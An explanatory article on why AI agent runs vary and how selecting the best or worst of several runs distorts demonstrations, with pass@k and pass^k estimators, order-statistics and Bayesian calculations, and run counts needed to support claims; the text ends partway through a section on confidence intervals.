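# When one demonstration run represents an AI agent's typical behaviour: repeated runs, best-case selection and the reporting of variation

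## Why runs differ and what a typical run could mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. It reads the task, calls a tool (such as a search engine, a shell command or a booking system), reads the result, and continues until it stops or uses up its budget. People often judge an agent's behaviour from a single run, such as a recording posted by a developer, a log printed in a paper or a sales demonstration. But the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so how much a demonstration shows about the agent's typical behaviour depends on how the other attempts went and how someone chose this one.

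### Run, trajectory, configuration, success rate

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls it a "trial", and simulation modellers call it a "replicate". A run's *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent did and what the environment returned. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write it as a chain that starts with the opening instructions, then alternates between the model's responses and the environment's replies until the last step. The trajectory includes the environment's replies because the model reads them before it produces anything further.

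The *configuration* is everything that stays the same between runs: the model, the software around it (often called a harness or scaffold), the prompt, the tools, the budget and the starting state. *Run-to-run variation* means differences in outcome or behaviour between runs of the same configuration on the same task. Two recordings made with different prompts come from different configurations, so comparing them reveals little about run-to-run variation.

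The *success rate* is the probability that one run of a given configuration succeeds at a given task. It depends on the task as much as on the agent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. The paper prints three of the problems, with single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so the average does not describe any of them well. A genuine recording of Codex solving the third problem would show something that happens about once in two hundred attempts.

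Whether a run counts as a success also depends on who checks it. Anthropic separates what an agent reports ("Your flight has been booked") from the outcome, whether the reservation exists in the database. Its engineers also describe a flight-booking task that the model Opus 4.5 "failed" as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Bugs in a test also sometimes block an agent, and the pass rate alone then understates its ability. This is partly why AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads trajectories alongside pass rates.

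### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs comes from the way language models generate text. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At 0.2, the lower-scoring token has a probability below 1%. The formula is undefined at 0, so by convention "temperature 0" means that the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, which is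 called greedy decoding.

The draws come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a model call with the same seed, weights, context, decoding procedure and numerical conditions gives the same output again. This makes a run reproducible but not necessarily typical, because a fixed seed repeats the same draws and does not show what other seeds would have given.

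Runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should make seeds irrelevant and every run identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which eight numbers that should sum to zero produce 102 different totals, depending on the order of addition.

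The order of addition can change from one request to the next because a server handles many people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A customer's output therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another popular explanation is that parallel processor cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for the computation that turns a context into token scores, because exactly the same batch of requests gives the same result to the last bit.

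Such differences are tiny, but greedy decoding can magnify them when two tokens almost tie. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where a small numerical change turns "eggs" into "butter" and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that batch size, the number of graphics processors and their version could each change greedy outputs significantly. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were affected most, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

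Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit formats largely removes the problem. Software that keeps the order of additions fixed also works, but it is slower. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 seconds with the fixed order. Both remedies require control of the machines. When someone else hosts the model, Hydari and Iqbal write, setting a seed usually cannot remove the numerical differences.

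Hydari and Iqbal trace further variation to sources outside the model: the documents and memories that the software puts into the model's context, the software's rules for parsing outputs and retrying after errors, and the environment, where databases and web pages change and services time out. A tester can freeze much of this with snapshots and recorded tool outputs. Doing so isolates the agent's own variation, but live pages are closer to what a user will meet, so the choice depends on the purpose of the test.

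Human users also add variation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents with a second language model playing the customer. The customer has a fixed written instruction, refined until only one final state of the shop's database counted as correct. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer phrased the same request differently from run to run. That was enough to make agents succeed in some runs and fail in others. Real customers presumably vary more, since they don't follow a fixed instruction.

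The most important of these sources will differ between agents. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied one deployed agent that searches documentation to answer questions about software products. They ran it ten times on each of 739 questions, keeping the model, tools, documents and decoding settings unchanged. They then compared runs in pairs and, where two answers differed in substance, looked for the first step at which the runs diverged. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in the search, for example when one issued four parallel queries and the other three. In only 18.0% of them, the runs took the same steps until the final text. The exact shares depend on the similarity thresholds the researchers chose, but most of the substantive variation arose well before the agent began to write its answer.

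### Two runs at temperature 0

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example that shows the exact token at which two runs diverged. They ran coding agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automated tests, and found that the overall score varied by several percentage points between repetitions. One of the issues concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its Paginator class divides long lists into pages, and the task was to add a method that lets programmers loop over the pages directly.

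Both runs used the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 with the same scaffold, and their first 93 generated tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first, the agent then looked inside a single file, whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. In the second, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, put the method where it belonged and passed the tests.

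Two runs cannot establish that one phrase decided the result, because many later tokens could also have gone either way. Testing the claim would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two phrases and comparing the success rates. The pair was also chosen as an illustration, so it may not be typical. But this one pair is enough to prove that a configuration at temperature 0 can both fail and succeed at the same task, and a viewer who saw only one of the runs would get the wrong idea of the agent.

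### Four meanings of "typical"

Which run counts as typical depends on what "typical" means. In an invented example, a support agent receives the same refund request twenty times. In nine runs it checks the account and refunds the right amount, within four to six steps. In seven it asks question after question and hands the customer to a human after twelve to fifteen steps. In four it refunds the wrong amount, after seven to nine steps.

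"Typical" may mean the *middle outcome*, the run at the centre when the runs are ordered by some measure. When these twenty runs are ordered by number of steps, the tenth and eleventh are both wrong refunds. Wrong refunds are the rarest of the three kinds of behaviour, but they fall in the middle because their step counts lie between those of the other two kinds. The middle outcome depends on the measure, so a report needs to state which measure it used.

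If "typical" means the *most common outcome*, the run to show is a correct refund. Most people probably have this meaning in mind, but showing only that run hides the eleven runs out of twenty that ended differently. Likewise, success is the most common outcome for an agent that succeeds six times in ten, but a single successful run doesn't show that the agent fails the other four times.

Someone more interested in how the agent works than in the outcome might look for the *most central behaviour*, meaning the run that most resembles the others (the medoid, in statistical language). This requires a measure of distance between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use two. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other compares the order of the actions, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn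 one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, while another reads, searches, edits and tests. The distance between them is 0 by frequency and 2/4, or 0.5, by order. Because the measures can disagree like this, each may pick out a different run as the most central.

An answer can be typical in what it tells the customer but unusual in its wording, so whether two answers count as the same depends on which is compared. Gupta and colleagues scored pairs of answers to the same question for shared meaning and shared wording, on scales that run up to 1, and got averages of 0.90 and 0.49 respectively. Their automated judge found a substantive difference in 8,092 of about 33,000 pairs, roughly a quarter.

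The last meaning replaces the single run with a *set of runs that covers the main kinds of behaviour*. Here, the set would contain one correct refund, one handover and one wrong refund. It should include their counts of nine, seven and four, since three clips side by side would otherwise suggest three equally likely outcomes. A set is more work for the viewer, but it is the only one of the four meanings that guarantees a wrong refund will be shown, whatever measure is used.

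Which meaning of "typical" to prefer depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues note that steady trajectories are valuable where auditors must be able to follow what an agent did, and may be unwelcome in open-ended creative work. But an agent that succeeds at a task half the time has no typical run in terms of success under any of these meanings, because it has no middle outcome and no most common one. Showing only one run of such an agent is misleading, whether that run succeeds or fails.

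### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators deal with this variation by counting successes over several runs, using three standard measures. *pass@1* is the average success rate over tasks with one attempt at each. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues adopted it from Kulal and colleagues (2019), who worked on turning pseudocode into programs. *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench for work such as customer service, in which an agent has to be right every time.

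For a task with a known success rate p and independent runs, the two probabilities are simple: 1 − (1 − p)^k for at least one success and p^k for all successes. Anthropic gives the example of a 75% success rate and three runs, where the chance of three successes is 0.75^3, about 42%. But nobody knows p. One could make exactly k runs per task and see what happens, which gives a very noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead made n runs per task, with n larger than k (they used 200), counted the successes c, and averaged over every possible way of choosing k runs from the n. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimators are:

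pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

The fraction in the upper formula is the share of selections that contain only failures, and the fraction in the lower formula is the share that contain only successes.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting c/n for p in the simple formulas gives a biased estimate of pass@k. For example, suppose the true success rate is one half and n and k are both 2, so that the true pass@2 is 75%. Two runs give no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Substituting c/n gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% for these outcomes, which average 62.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The combinatorial estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

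Suppose agents A and B each attempt four tasks, with ten runs per task. Agent A succeeds 10, 8, 2 and 0 times, and agent B succeeds 5 times on every task.

| Task | A: successes | A: pass@5 | A: pass^5 | B: successes | B: pass@5 | B: pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 5 of 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 100% | 22.2% | 5 of 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 77.8% | 0% | 5 of 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
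| 4 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 5 of 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 50% | 69% | 31% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten. Agent A failed eight of its ten runs on task 3, so 56 of the 252 selections contain only failures, and the other 77.8% (1 − 56/252) include at least one success. Agent B failed five of its ten runs on each task, so for each task one of the 252 selections contains only failures.

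The two agents have the same pass@1, but any run of A on task 1 or task 4 shows what A does on that task, while no run of B represents its behaviour on any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)^2 over tasks, where p is the observed share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 when all runs of a given task have the same outcome, for every task, and 0 when the agent succeeds on half its runs of every task. Agent A scores 0.68 and agent B scores 0.

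B's estimated pass@5 of 99.6% and pass^5 of 0.4% may differ from the true values. If B's true success rate were exactly one half on each task, the true values would be 96.9% and 3.1%. The estimators are right on average over many sets of ten runs, but the estimates from any one set can be off.

Actual agents seem to lie between A and B. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, the best of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61^8), so the agent must have been dependable on a fair number of tasks and poor on others. Newer models show the same mixture, with higher success rates. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate software products through tools, the leading model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8% over three runs per task. It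 succeeded at least once on 87.6% of the tasks and all three times on 58.8%, so 28.8% of the tasks had both a success and a failure.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistency. The choice can greatly change a comparison, because agents with similar best attempts may differ widely in reliability. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) mentions another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, which runs each task five times. Scores on APIFlow-Bench span 44 points when all five runs must succeed, but only 7 when the best of the five counts.

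Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of taking the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle who already knows the tests. A programmer with a good set of tests can choose this way, and so can a presenter who looks through recordings and shows the best one. A customer who runs the agent once has no other attempts to choose from, so pass@k doesn't describe the result they should expect.

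## What showing the best of several runs does: the mathematics

If a presenter makes ten runs and posts only the best one, the recording is genuine, but viewers can't tell from it that there were nine others. How misleading it is depends on the number of runs, how much they vary, and what viewers assume about the *selection rule*, which is how the presenter chose the run to show. This section covers *best-of-N selection*, in which the presenter makes N runs and shows only the best.

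### The chance of having a success to show

For a pass/fail task with success rate p and independent runs, all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the presenter has at least one success to show is therefore the pass@k of a single task, with N in place of k:

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation* (Ivković, Jakobović and Golub, 2016) tabulates this formula for algorithms that search for good solutions partly at random. With a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 41% for 5 runs, 65% for 10, 88% for 20 and 96% for 30. It passes 90% at 22 runs, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. An agent with this success rate will therefore usually produce at least one successful recording in 22 runs.

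When the success rate p is low, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/p runs. The Codex problem with a success rate of 0.005 would take 460 runs. That is a lot to record by hand, but a script can do it. Even the 200 runs per problem in the original Codex evaluation would have a 63% chance of including at least one success.

Selection has an even larger effect on a reel of several tasks. Suppose a presenter wants to show an agent succeeding at five tasks, each with a 10% success rate. With one run per task, the chance of five successes is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If the presenter runs each task 22 times and shows the best run of each, the chance is about 60%.

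The success rate in the formula must be the agent's rate on the task shown, not a benchmark average. If that rate is zero, no number of runs will produce a success to show. A selected success therefore establishes that the agent can do the task at least sometimes.

### How far the best score lies above the rest

Many tasks have a score instead of a pass or fail. To see where the best of N scores falls, we can rank each run from 0 to 1 by the share of all possible runs of the configuration that would score lower. If ties are negligible, a single random run is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N runs has a rank below u only if all N runs do, which has probability u^N, so its average rank is N/(N + 1). The same average follows from the fact that N random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point lies one gap below the top.

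This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but the distance in points depends on that shape. For scores that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for the expected value of each ranked score, and a University of Washington table lists the results in standard deviations from the mean.

| Runs made (N) | Average rank of the best run | Chance that the best run is in the middle half of all runs | Average excess over the mean (normal scores) |
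|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 24% | 1.16 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.91 | 5.6% | 1.54 standard deviations |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 1.87 standard deviations |

If we call a run typical when it is in the middle half, with a rank between 0.25 and 0.75, then the best of N runs is typical when all N ranks are below 0.75 but not all are below 0.25. The chance of this is 0.75^N − 0.25^N, which is about one in eighteen for ten runs.

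If an agent's scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 5 runs averages 71.6, the best of 10 averages 75.4 and the best of 20 averages 78.7. The first few extra runs add the most. Going from 1 run to 5 adds 11.6 points, while going from 20 to 39 adds less than 3. A presenter who says "we only tried it a few times" has therefore not ruled out a large exaggeration. A small spread would rule it out, because with a standard deviation of 2, even the best of 20 runs averages only 63.7.

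### What a viewer can infer from a success

Suppose a viewer considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before watching. This is a *uniform prior*, and under it the expected success rate is 1/2. If the viewer then sees all N runs that were made, and c of them succeeded, the expected rate becomes (c + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. A single successful run, shown without selection, raises the expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3.

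Now let the presenter make N runs and show a success whenever there is one. The viewer doesn't learn c, only that c is not zero. Under a uniform prior, every count from 0 to N was equally likely beforehand, so the counts from 1 to N remain equally likely, and their average is (N + 1)/2. Putting this average in place of c gives the expected rate:

((N + 1)/2 + 1) / (N + 2) = (N + 3) / (2(N + 2))

For N = 1, the viewer's estimate of the agent's success rate is 2/3, as it should be. The estimate falls to 0.57 for 5 runs, 0.54 for 10 and 0.52 for 20. Seeing the best of ten runs succeed tells the viewer little because almost any agent would succeed at least once in ten runs.

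The absence of any success is far more informative. If all ten runs fail, the expected rate drops to 1/12, or about 0.08. But viewers can conclude this only if they know the ten runs took place, and presenters rarely announce a demonstration and then fail to deliver it.

Suppose that the agent succeeded once in ten runs. A viewer who thinks the clip shows an unselected run expects a success rate of 0.67. One who knows the selection rule and the number of runs expects 0.54, and one who also knows the number of successes expects 2/12, or 0.17. Knowing the selection rule and the number of runs removes some of the error, but most of it remains until the presenter also gives the number of successes.

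Three successful clips selected from the same ten runs raise the expected success rate less than three unselected successes in a row, which would raise it to 4/5. If the presenter made ten runs and would show three successes whenever there were at least three, the success counts from 3 to 10 remain equally likely. They average 6.5, so the expected rate is 7.5/12, or about 0.63.

The uniform prior is convenient but generous for a hard task. A viewer with lower expectations might start from a prior that favours low rates and averages 10% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). An unselected success then raises the expected rate to 18%, and a success selected from ten runs raises it to 14.5%. Selection removes less of the evidence than it does under the uniform prior, because ten runs of a weak agent might well have produced no success.

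### When the number of runs is unknown

Usually the viewer doesn't know N. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this as a game in which a sender may run extra experiments and disclose only some of the outcomes, and the receiver can't observe how many experiments were run. The paper defines the receiver's *naive belief* as the one that would be correct if the sender had disclosed every outcome. For a viewer who starts with a uniform prior and sees a single successful clip, the naive belief gives an expected success rate of 2/3.

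A less naive viewer spreads some probability over the possible values of N. Say the viewer thinks it equally likely that the presenter made one run or ten. Averaging 0.67 and 0.54 would give 0.60, but this is slightly wrong, because the success is itself evidence about N. With one run, the presenter would have had a success to show half the time, and with ten runs, ten times in eleven. Seeing a success therefore raises the probability of ten runs from 50% to 65%, and the expected success rate is 0.59. The general formula, with w(N) for the viewer's initial probability of each N, is

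expected rate = Σ w(N) · [1/2 − 1/((N + 1)(N + 2))] / Σ w(N) · [N/(N + 1)]

The answer always lies between 1/2 and 2/3. If the viewer suspects that there were hundreds of runs, it will be close to 1/2, and the viewer will have learned almost nothing about the success rate from the clip.

This calculation assumes that the presenter chose N without regard to how good the agent was. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) makes a similar assumption in its model of a receiver who does not know how much data the sender has: the amount of data does not depend on the state of the world the receiver wants to learn. But presenters may not behave like this, and many would keep going until a run works, which takes longer with a worse agent. A presenter with unlimited patience eventually gets a success from any agent whose success rate is above zero, so seeing that success leaves the viewer's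 expected rate at 1/2. If the presenter adds "it worked on the tenth attempt", the viewer knows that there was one success in ten runs and can lower the expected rate to 0.17.

When runs are scored, a viewer who knows N may learn more from the best run than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest observations from a larger sample with the same amount of random data, and finds that the shape of the distribution determines which is more informative. An earlier version (2018) gives normally distributed noise as a case where selection increases accuracy if the evaluator anticipates it.

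This is because the best of ten normal scores varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation about 0.59 times as large. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, a viewer who knows that the clip is the best of ten can subtract 15.4 points and estimate the agent's average with a typical error of about 6 points, compared with 10 points from one random run. But the viewer has to know the number of runs, the standard deviation and the shape of the distribution, and a clip shows none of these. A viewer who subtracts nothing overestimates the average by about 15 points. Experiments can test whether people make such corrections. In one of them, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the evaluators deviated significantly from the theory's predictions.

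### Why the best run favours erratic agents

The exaggeration grows with the spread of the scores, so it also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents have normally distributed scores. A steady one averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15. A user who runs each once will get the better score from the steady agent about 74% of the time. But the best of ten runs averages 77.7 for the steady agent and 83.1 for the erratic one. The erratic agent has the higher best score on average once each agent has at least four runs.

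Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, warned about this in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained programs to play five Atari video games using three learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each combination. Each trained program then played its game 100 times. This separated two kinds of variation that researchers often confuse: differences between programs trained from different seeds, and differences between repeated plays by the same program.

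The second kind was large. On Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, so few games scored close to the reported average of 209.3 ± 3.2. (The ± 3.2 is the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual scores.) For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores had two peaks, and the average of about 2,425 was among the least common scores. With only a few games per program, some seeds could easily have looked better than others when the programs performed alike. Choosing a program by its maximum score did not guarantee a good one in any of the sets examined.

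Clary and colleagues take the statistical explanation from earlier work by Jensen and Cohen, who used the term *multiple comparisons procedure* for any process that generates several candidates, estimates a score for each and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's score is too high on average, because most winners are partly good and partly lucky. Candidates whose scores vary more are more likely to get a luckily high score.

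Averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts, scores each by its average over four runs, and keeps the best. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10, the four-run averages have a standard deviation of 5, and the winning prompt will look, on average, 7.7 points better than it is. Clary and colleagues note that the bias increases with the number of candidates and the variability of their scores, and decreases with more testing. One remedy they list, which is easy to apply to agents, is to run the winner again and report only the new scores. The new runs had no part in the selection, so the luck that helped the candidate win doesn't carry over.

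### The defence that users can keep the best run too

Some people defend reporting the best run because it is what users get. If a developer can run a coding agent ten times overnight and merge the version that passes the tests, the average run matters little. Researchers on evolutionary computation, whose algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by random variation and selection, have argued about this for more than twenty years. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) recounts that Eiben and Jelasity proposed the best result as a measure because people with a practical problem often want the best solution from several runs.

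In *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, Birattari and Dorigo (2007) set out to refute the main argument for reporting the best result. They objected that another researcher cannot reproduce that result, but conceded that it is "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm N times and use the best solution.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain that someone who runs algorithm A several times and keeps the best result is using a different algorithm. They write it as A^N, where N is the number of runs. A^N is also random, since another N runs would have a different maximum. One maximum is therefore a single run of A^N, and measuring the performance of A^N takes several such runs, each consisting of N runs of A. Publishing one maximum repeats the mistake of judging a random algorithm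 by a single run, and comparing that maximum with a rival's average score adds a second mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found maximums compared with averages in published Atari results, where the mismatch was large enough to reverse a ranking.

For the agent with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten runs averages 75.4, with a standard deviation of about 6. Two presenters who each ran this agent ten times could honestly report best scores of 70 and 81. A presenter who has made 100 runs can show this variation by dividing them at random into ten batches of ten and reporting the best score from each. For pass/fail tasks, the standard pass@k estimator uses the data more fully because it averages over every possible batch of k runs.

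Ivković and colleagues propose reporting a quantile, the level of quality that a single run reaches with a stated probability p. The chance that at least one of N runs reaches that level is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If one run has a 50% chance of reaching it, the best of four has about a 94% chance. Other researchers can reproduce the quantile, and it is useful whether a user runs the algorithm once or many times. Ivković and colleagues count variability as an advantage when a user keeps only the best result, because the user gains from a wide spread on the good side and loses nothing from the bad runs.

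They also make one exception for the single best result. If it improves on the best known solution to a problem, they say, researchers should report it as information about the problem rather than about the algorithm. The same applies to a valid mathematical proof that an agent finds on its thousandth attempt. The proof is as good as any other, but it does not show that the agent can find proofs reliably.

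### When the defence holds

The defence works only if the user can easily recognise a success. Optimisation researchers can, because their problems come with a formula that scores each solution. A programmer with thorough tests is in nearly the same position. A market analysis from an agent is harder to judge, and checking ten of them may take longer than writing one.

Even with a fairly good check, a user choosing among several runs can end up with a success much less often than with a perfect one. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time, and the user's check accepts every success but also one failure in ten. In 100 runs, the check accepts on average 10 successes and 9 failures, so an accepted run is a real success only 53% of the time. More runs don't change this share; they only make it more likely that the check accepts something. With 22 runs, a perfect check gives the user a success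 90% of the time, compared with 52% for the imperfect check if the user keeps the first run it accepts. A presenter who picks the best clip usually has a better check, for instance because they know the right answer in advance.

The failed attempts must also do no harm. At a 10% success rate, an agent fails nine times on average before it first succeeds. If it works on a copy of a code repository, the user can delete the bad copies. If it sends emails or issues refunds, customers have already received the faulty ones. Suppose one failure in twenty does serious damage, such as deleting data that nobody has backed up. Each run then has a 10% chance of success and a 4.5% chance of damage, so a user who repeats the task until it succeeds has a 31% chance (4.5/14.5) of suffering damage before the first success.

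If both conditions hold, it is fair to demonstrate the best of N runs, as long as the presenter states N and explains how the run was selected. The system being demonstrated is then the agent with N attempts and a check, and its cost includes all N attempts.

### Choosing the worst run

Critics also select when they show an agent's worst run, and the same mathematics applies in reverse. On average, a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the agent's runs would score below the worst of N. For normally distributed scores, the expected worst of ten runs is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The documentation for *evNormOrdStats*, a function in the statistics package EnvStats, gives this as a worked example. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N runs is 1 − p^N. A 90% chance of at least one failure takes 22 runs for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and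 230 runs for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

The viewer should therefore discount a selected failure as heavily as a selected success. With a uniform prior, an unselected failure lowers the expected success rate from 1/2 to 1/3, but a failure picked from ten runs lowers it only to 0.46. When an agent has millions of users and some of them post its mistakes, the effective N is enormous, and one more posted mistake is almost no evidence of how often mistakes happen.

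Choosing the worst run penalises the erratic agents that choosing the best run favours. An agent with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 15 usually beats the steady agent with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, yet its worst run in ten averages 57, against 62 for the steady one. Agarwal and colleagues' argument also applies to the worst run, because a single minimum is only one result of "run N times and keep the worst", and minimums from different numbers of runs are not comparable. For an agent with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a critic who makes 5 runs will report a worst score of about 48, and one who makes 20 will report about 41. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* recommends quantiles for bad-case performance too. The score that 90% of this agent's runs exceed is about 47, regardless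 of how many runs the critic makes.

A user has to make N runs, recognise the best and discard the others to benefit from the best of N, but the worst of N can do harm without anyone selecting it. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster each day. A test of 100 random runs would reveal the problem only about 1% of the time, and the 90% quantile would not reflect it. An operator can therefore learn more about rare, severe failures by deliberately searching for the worst run than by looking at a typical one, although the run found this way does not show how often such failures occur.

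## How many runs are needed before a chosen run is typical

The number of runs needed depends on what the presenter claims about the recording. Supporting the claim "it usually does about this well" takes far fewer runs than supporting "it almost never deletes customer data". The table shows how many independent runs of one configuration on one task are needed to support various claims. Comparing two agents usually takes more.

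| Claim | Runs needed | Chance or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run shown is in the middle half of all runs by score | 9, showing the median | 90% |
| The run shown is in the middle fifth | 67, showing the median | 90% |
| The outcome shown is the more common one, for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time | 5, showing the majority outcome | 94% |
| The same, for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time | 41, showing the majority outcome | 90% |
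| The true success rate is within 10 points of the observed one | 96 at worst | 95% |
| Fewer than 5% of runs fail | 59, with no failures | 95% |
| Fewer than 1% of runs fail | 299, with no failures | 95% |
| At least 95% of runs score between the lowest and highest seen | 93 | 95% |

### Showing a middling run

If runs have scores, a presenter who wants to show a middling one can make an odd number of runs, N = 2m + 1, and show the median, which has m runs below it and m above. As before, a run's rank is the share of all possible runs that would score lower. The median has a rank near u if m of the other runs rank below u and m rank above it. These events have probabilities u^m and (1 − u)^m, and there are (2m + 1)!/(m! m!) ways to assign the runs to their places. The density of the median's rank is therefore

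f(u) = (2m + 1)!/(m! m!) · u^m · (1 − u)^m

This is the *Beta distribution* with both parameters equal to m + 1. Its average is 1/2 and its standard deviation is 1/(2√(N + 2)), so the median's rank moves closer to the middle as N grows.

The median of three runs has a 69% chance of being in the middle half, between ranks 0.25 and 0.75. It ranks below 0.25 only if at least two of the three runs do, which has probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%, and it is equally likely to rank above 0.75. The chance of being in the middle half is 50% for a single run, 79% for the median of 5 runs, 90% for 9 and 97% for 15. For the best of nine runs, it is only 7.5%.

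Nine runs are a reasonable number if "typical" means the middle half of the agent's results, but too few for a stricter definition. The median of nine runs falls in the middle fifth, between the 40th and 60th percentiles, only 47% of the time, and raising this to 90% takes about 67 runs.

These figures hold for any distribution of scores without ties, but they concern only the rank. If half of an agent's runs score around 20 and the other half around 80, the median run will come from one group, and the viewer will learn nothing about the other.

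### Showing the more common outcome

A pass/fail task has no middling score. The presenter can instead show whichever outcome occurred in most of the runs, but the rarer outcome sometimes wins by chance. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, the probability that at least five of nine runs succeed is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(9 − k) = 0.73

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a presenter runs it nine times and shows a run with the majority outcome. That run will be a success 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the presenter would wrongly conclude that the agent usually fails. A single random run would show a success 60% of the time, so the eight extra runs add only 13 percentage points. Reaching 90% takes 41 runs, or more than 160 if the agent succeeds 55% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time, five runs are enough for 94%.

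This rule therefore requires the most runs when an agent succeeds about half the time, which is also when the rule is least useful. Whether the success rate is slightly above or below half hardly matters to a user, who will see both outcomes often. For such an agent, the presenter should estimate the success rate from the runs and print it beside the clip.

### Stating the success rate

The success rate observed in n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. A 95% *confidence interval*, a range that expresses uncertainty about an average or a rate, extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. If many testers each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a margin of h on either side, the number of runs is

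n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h²

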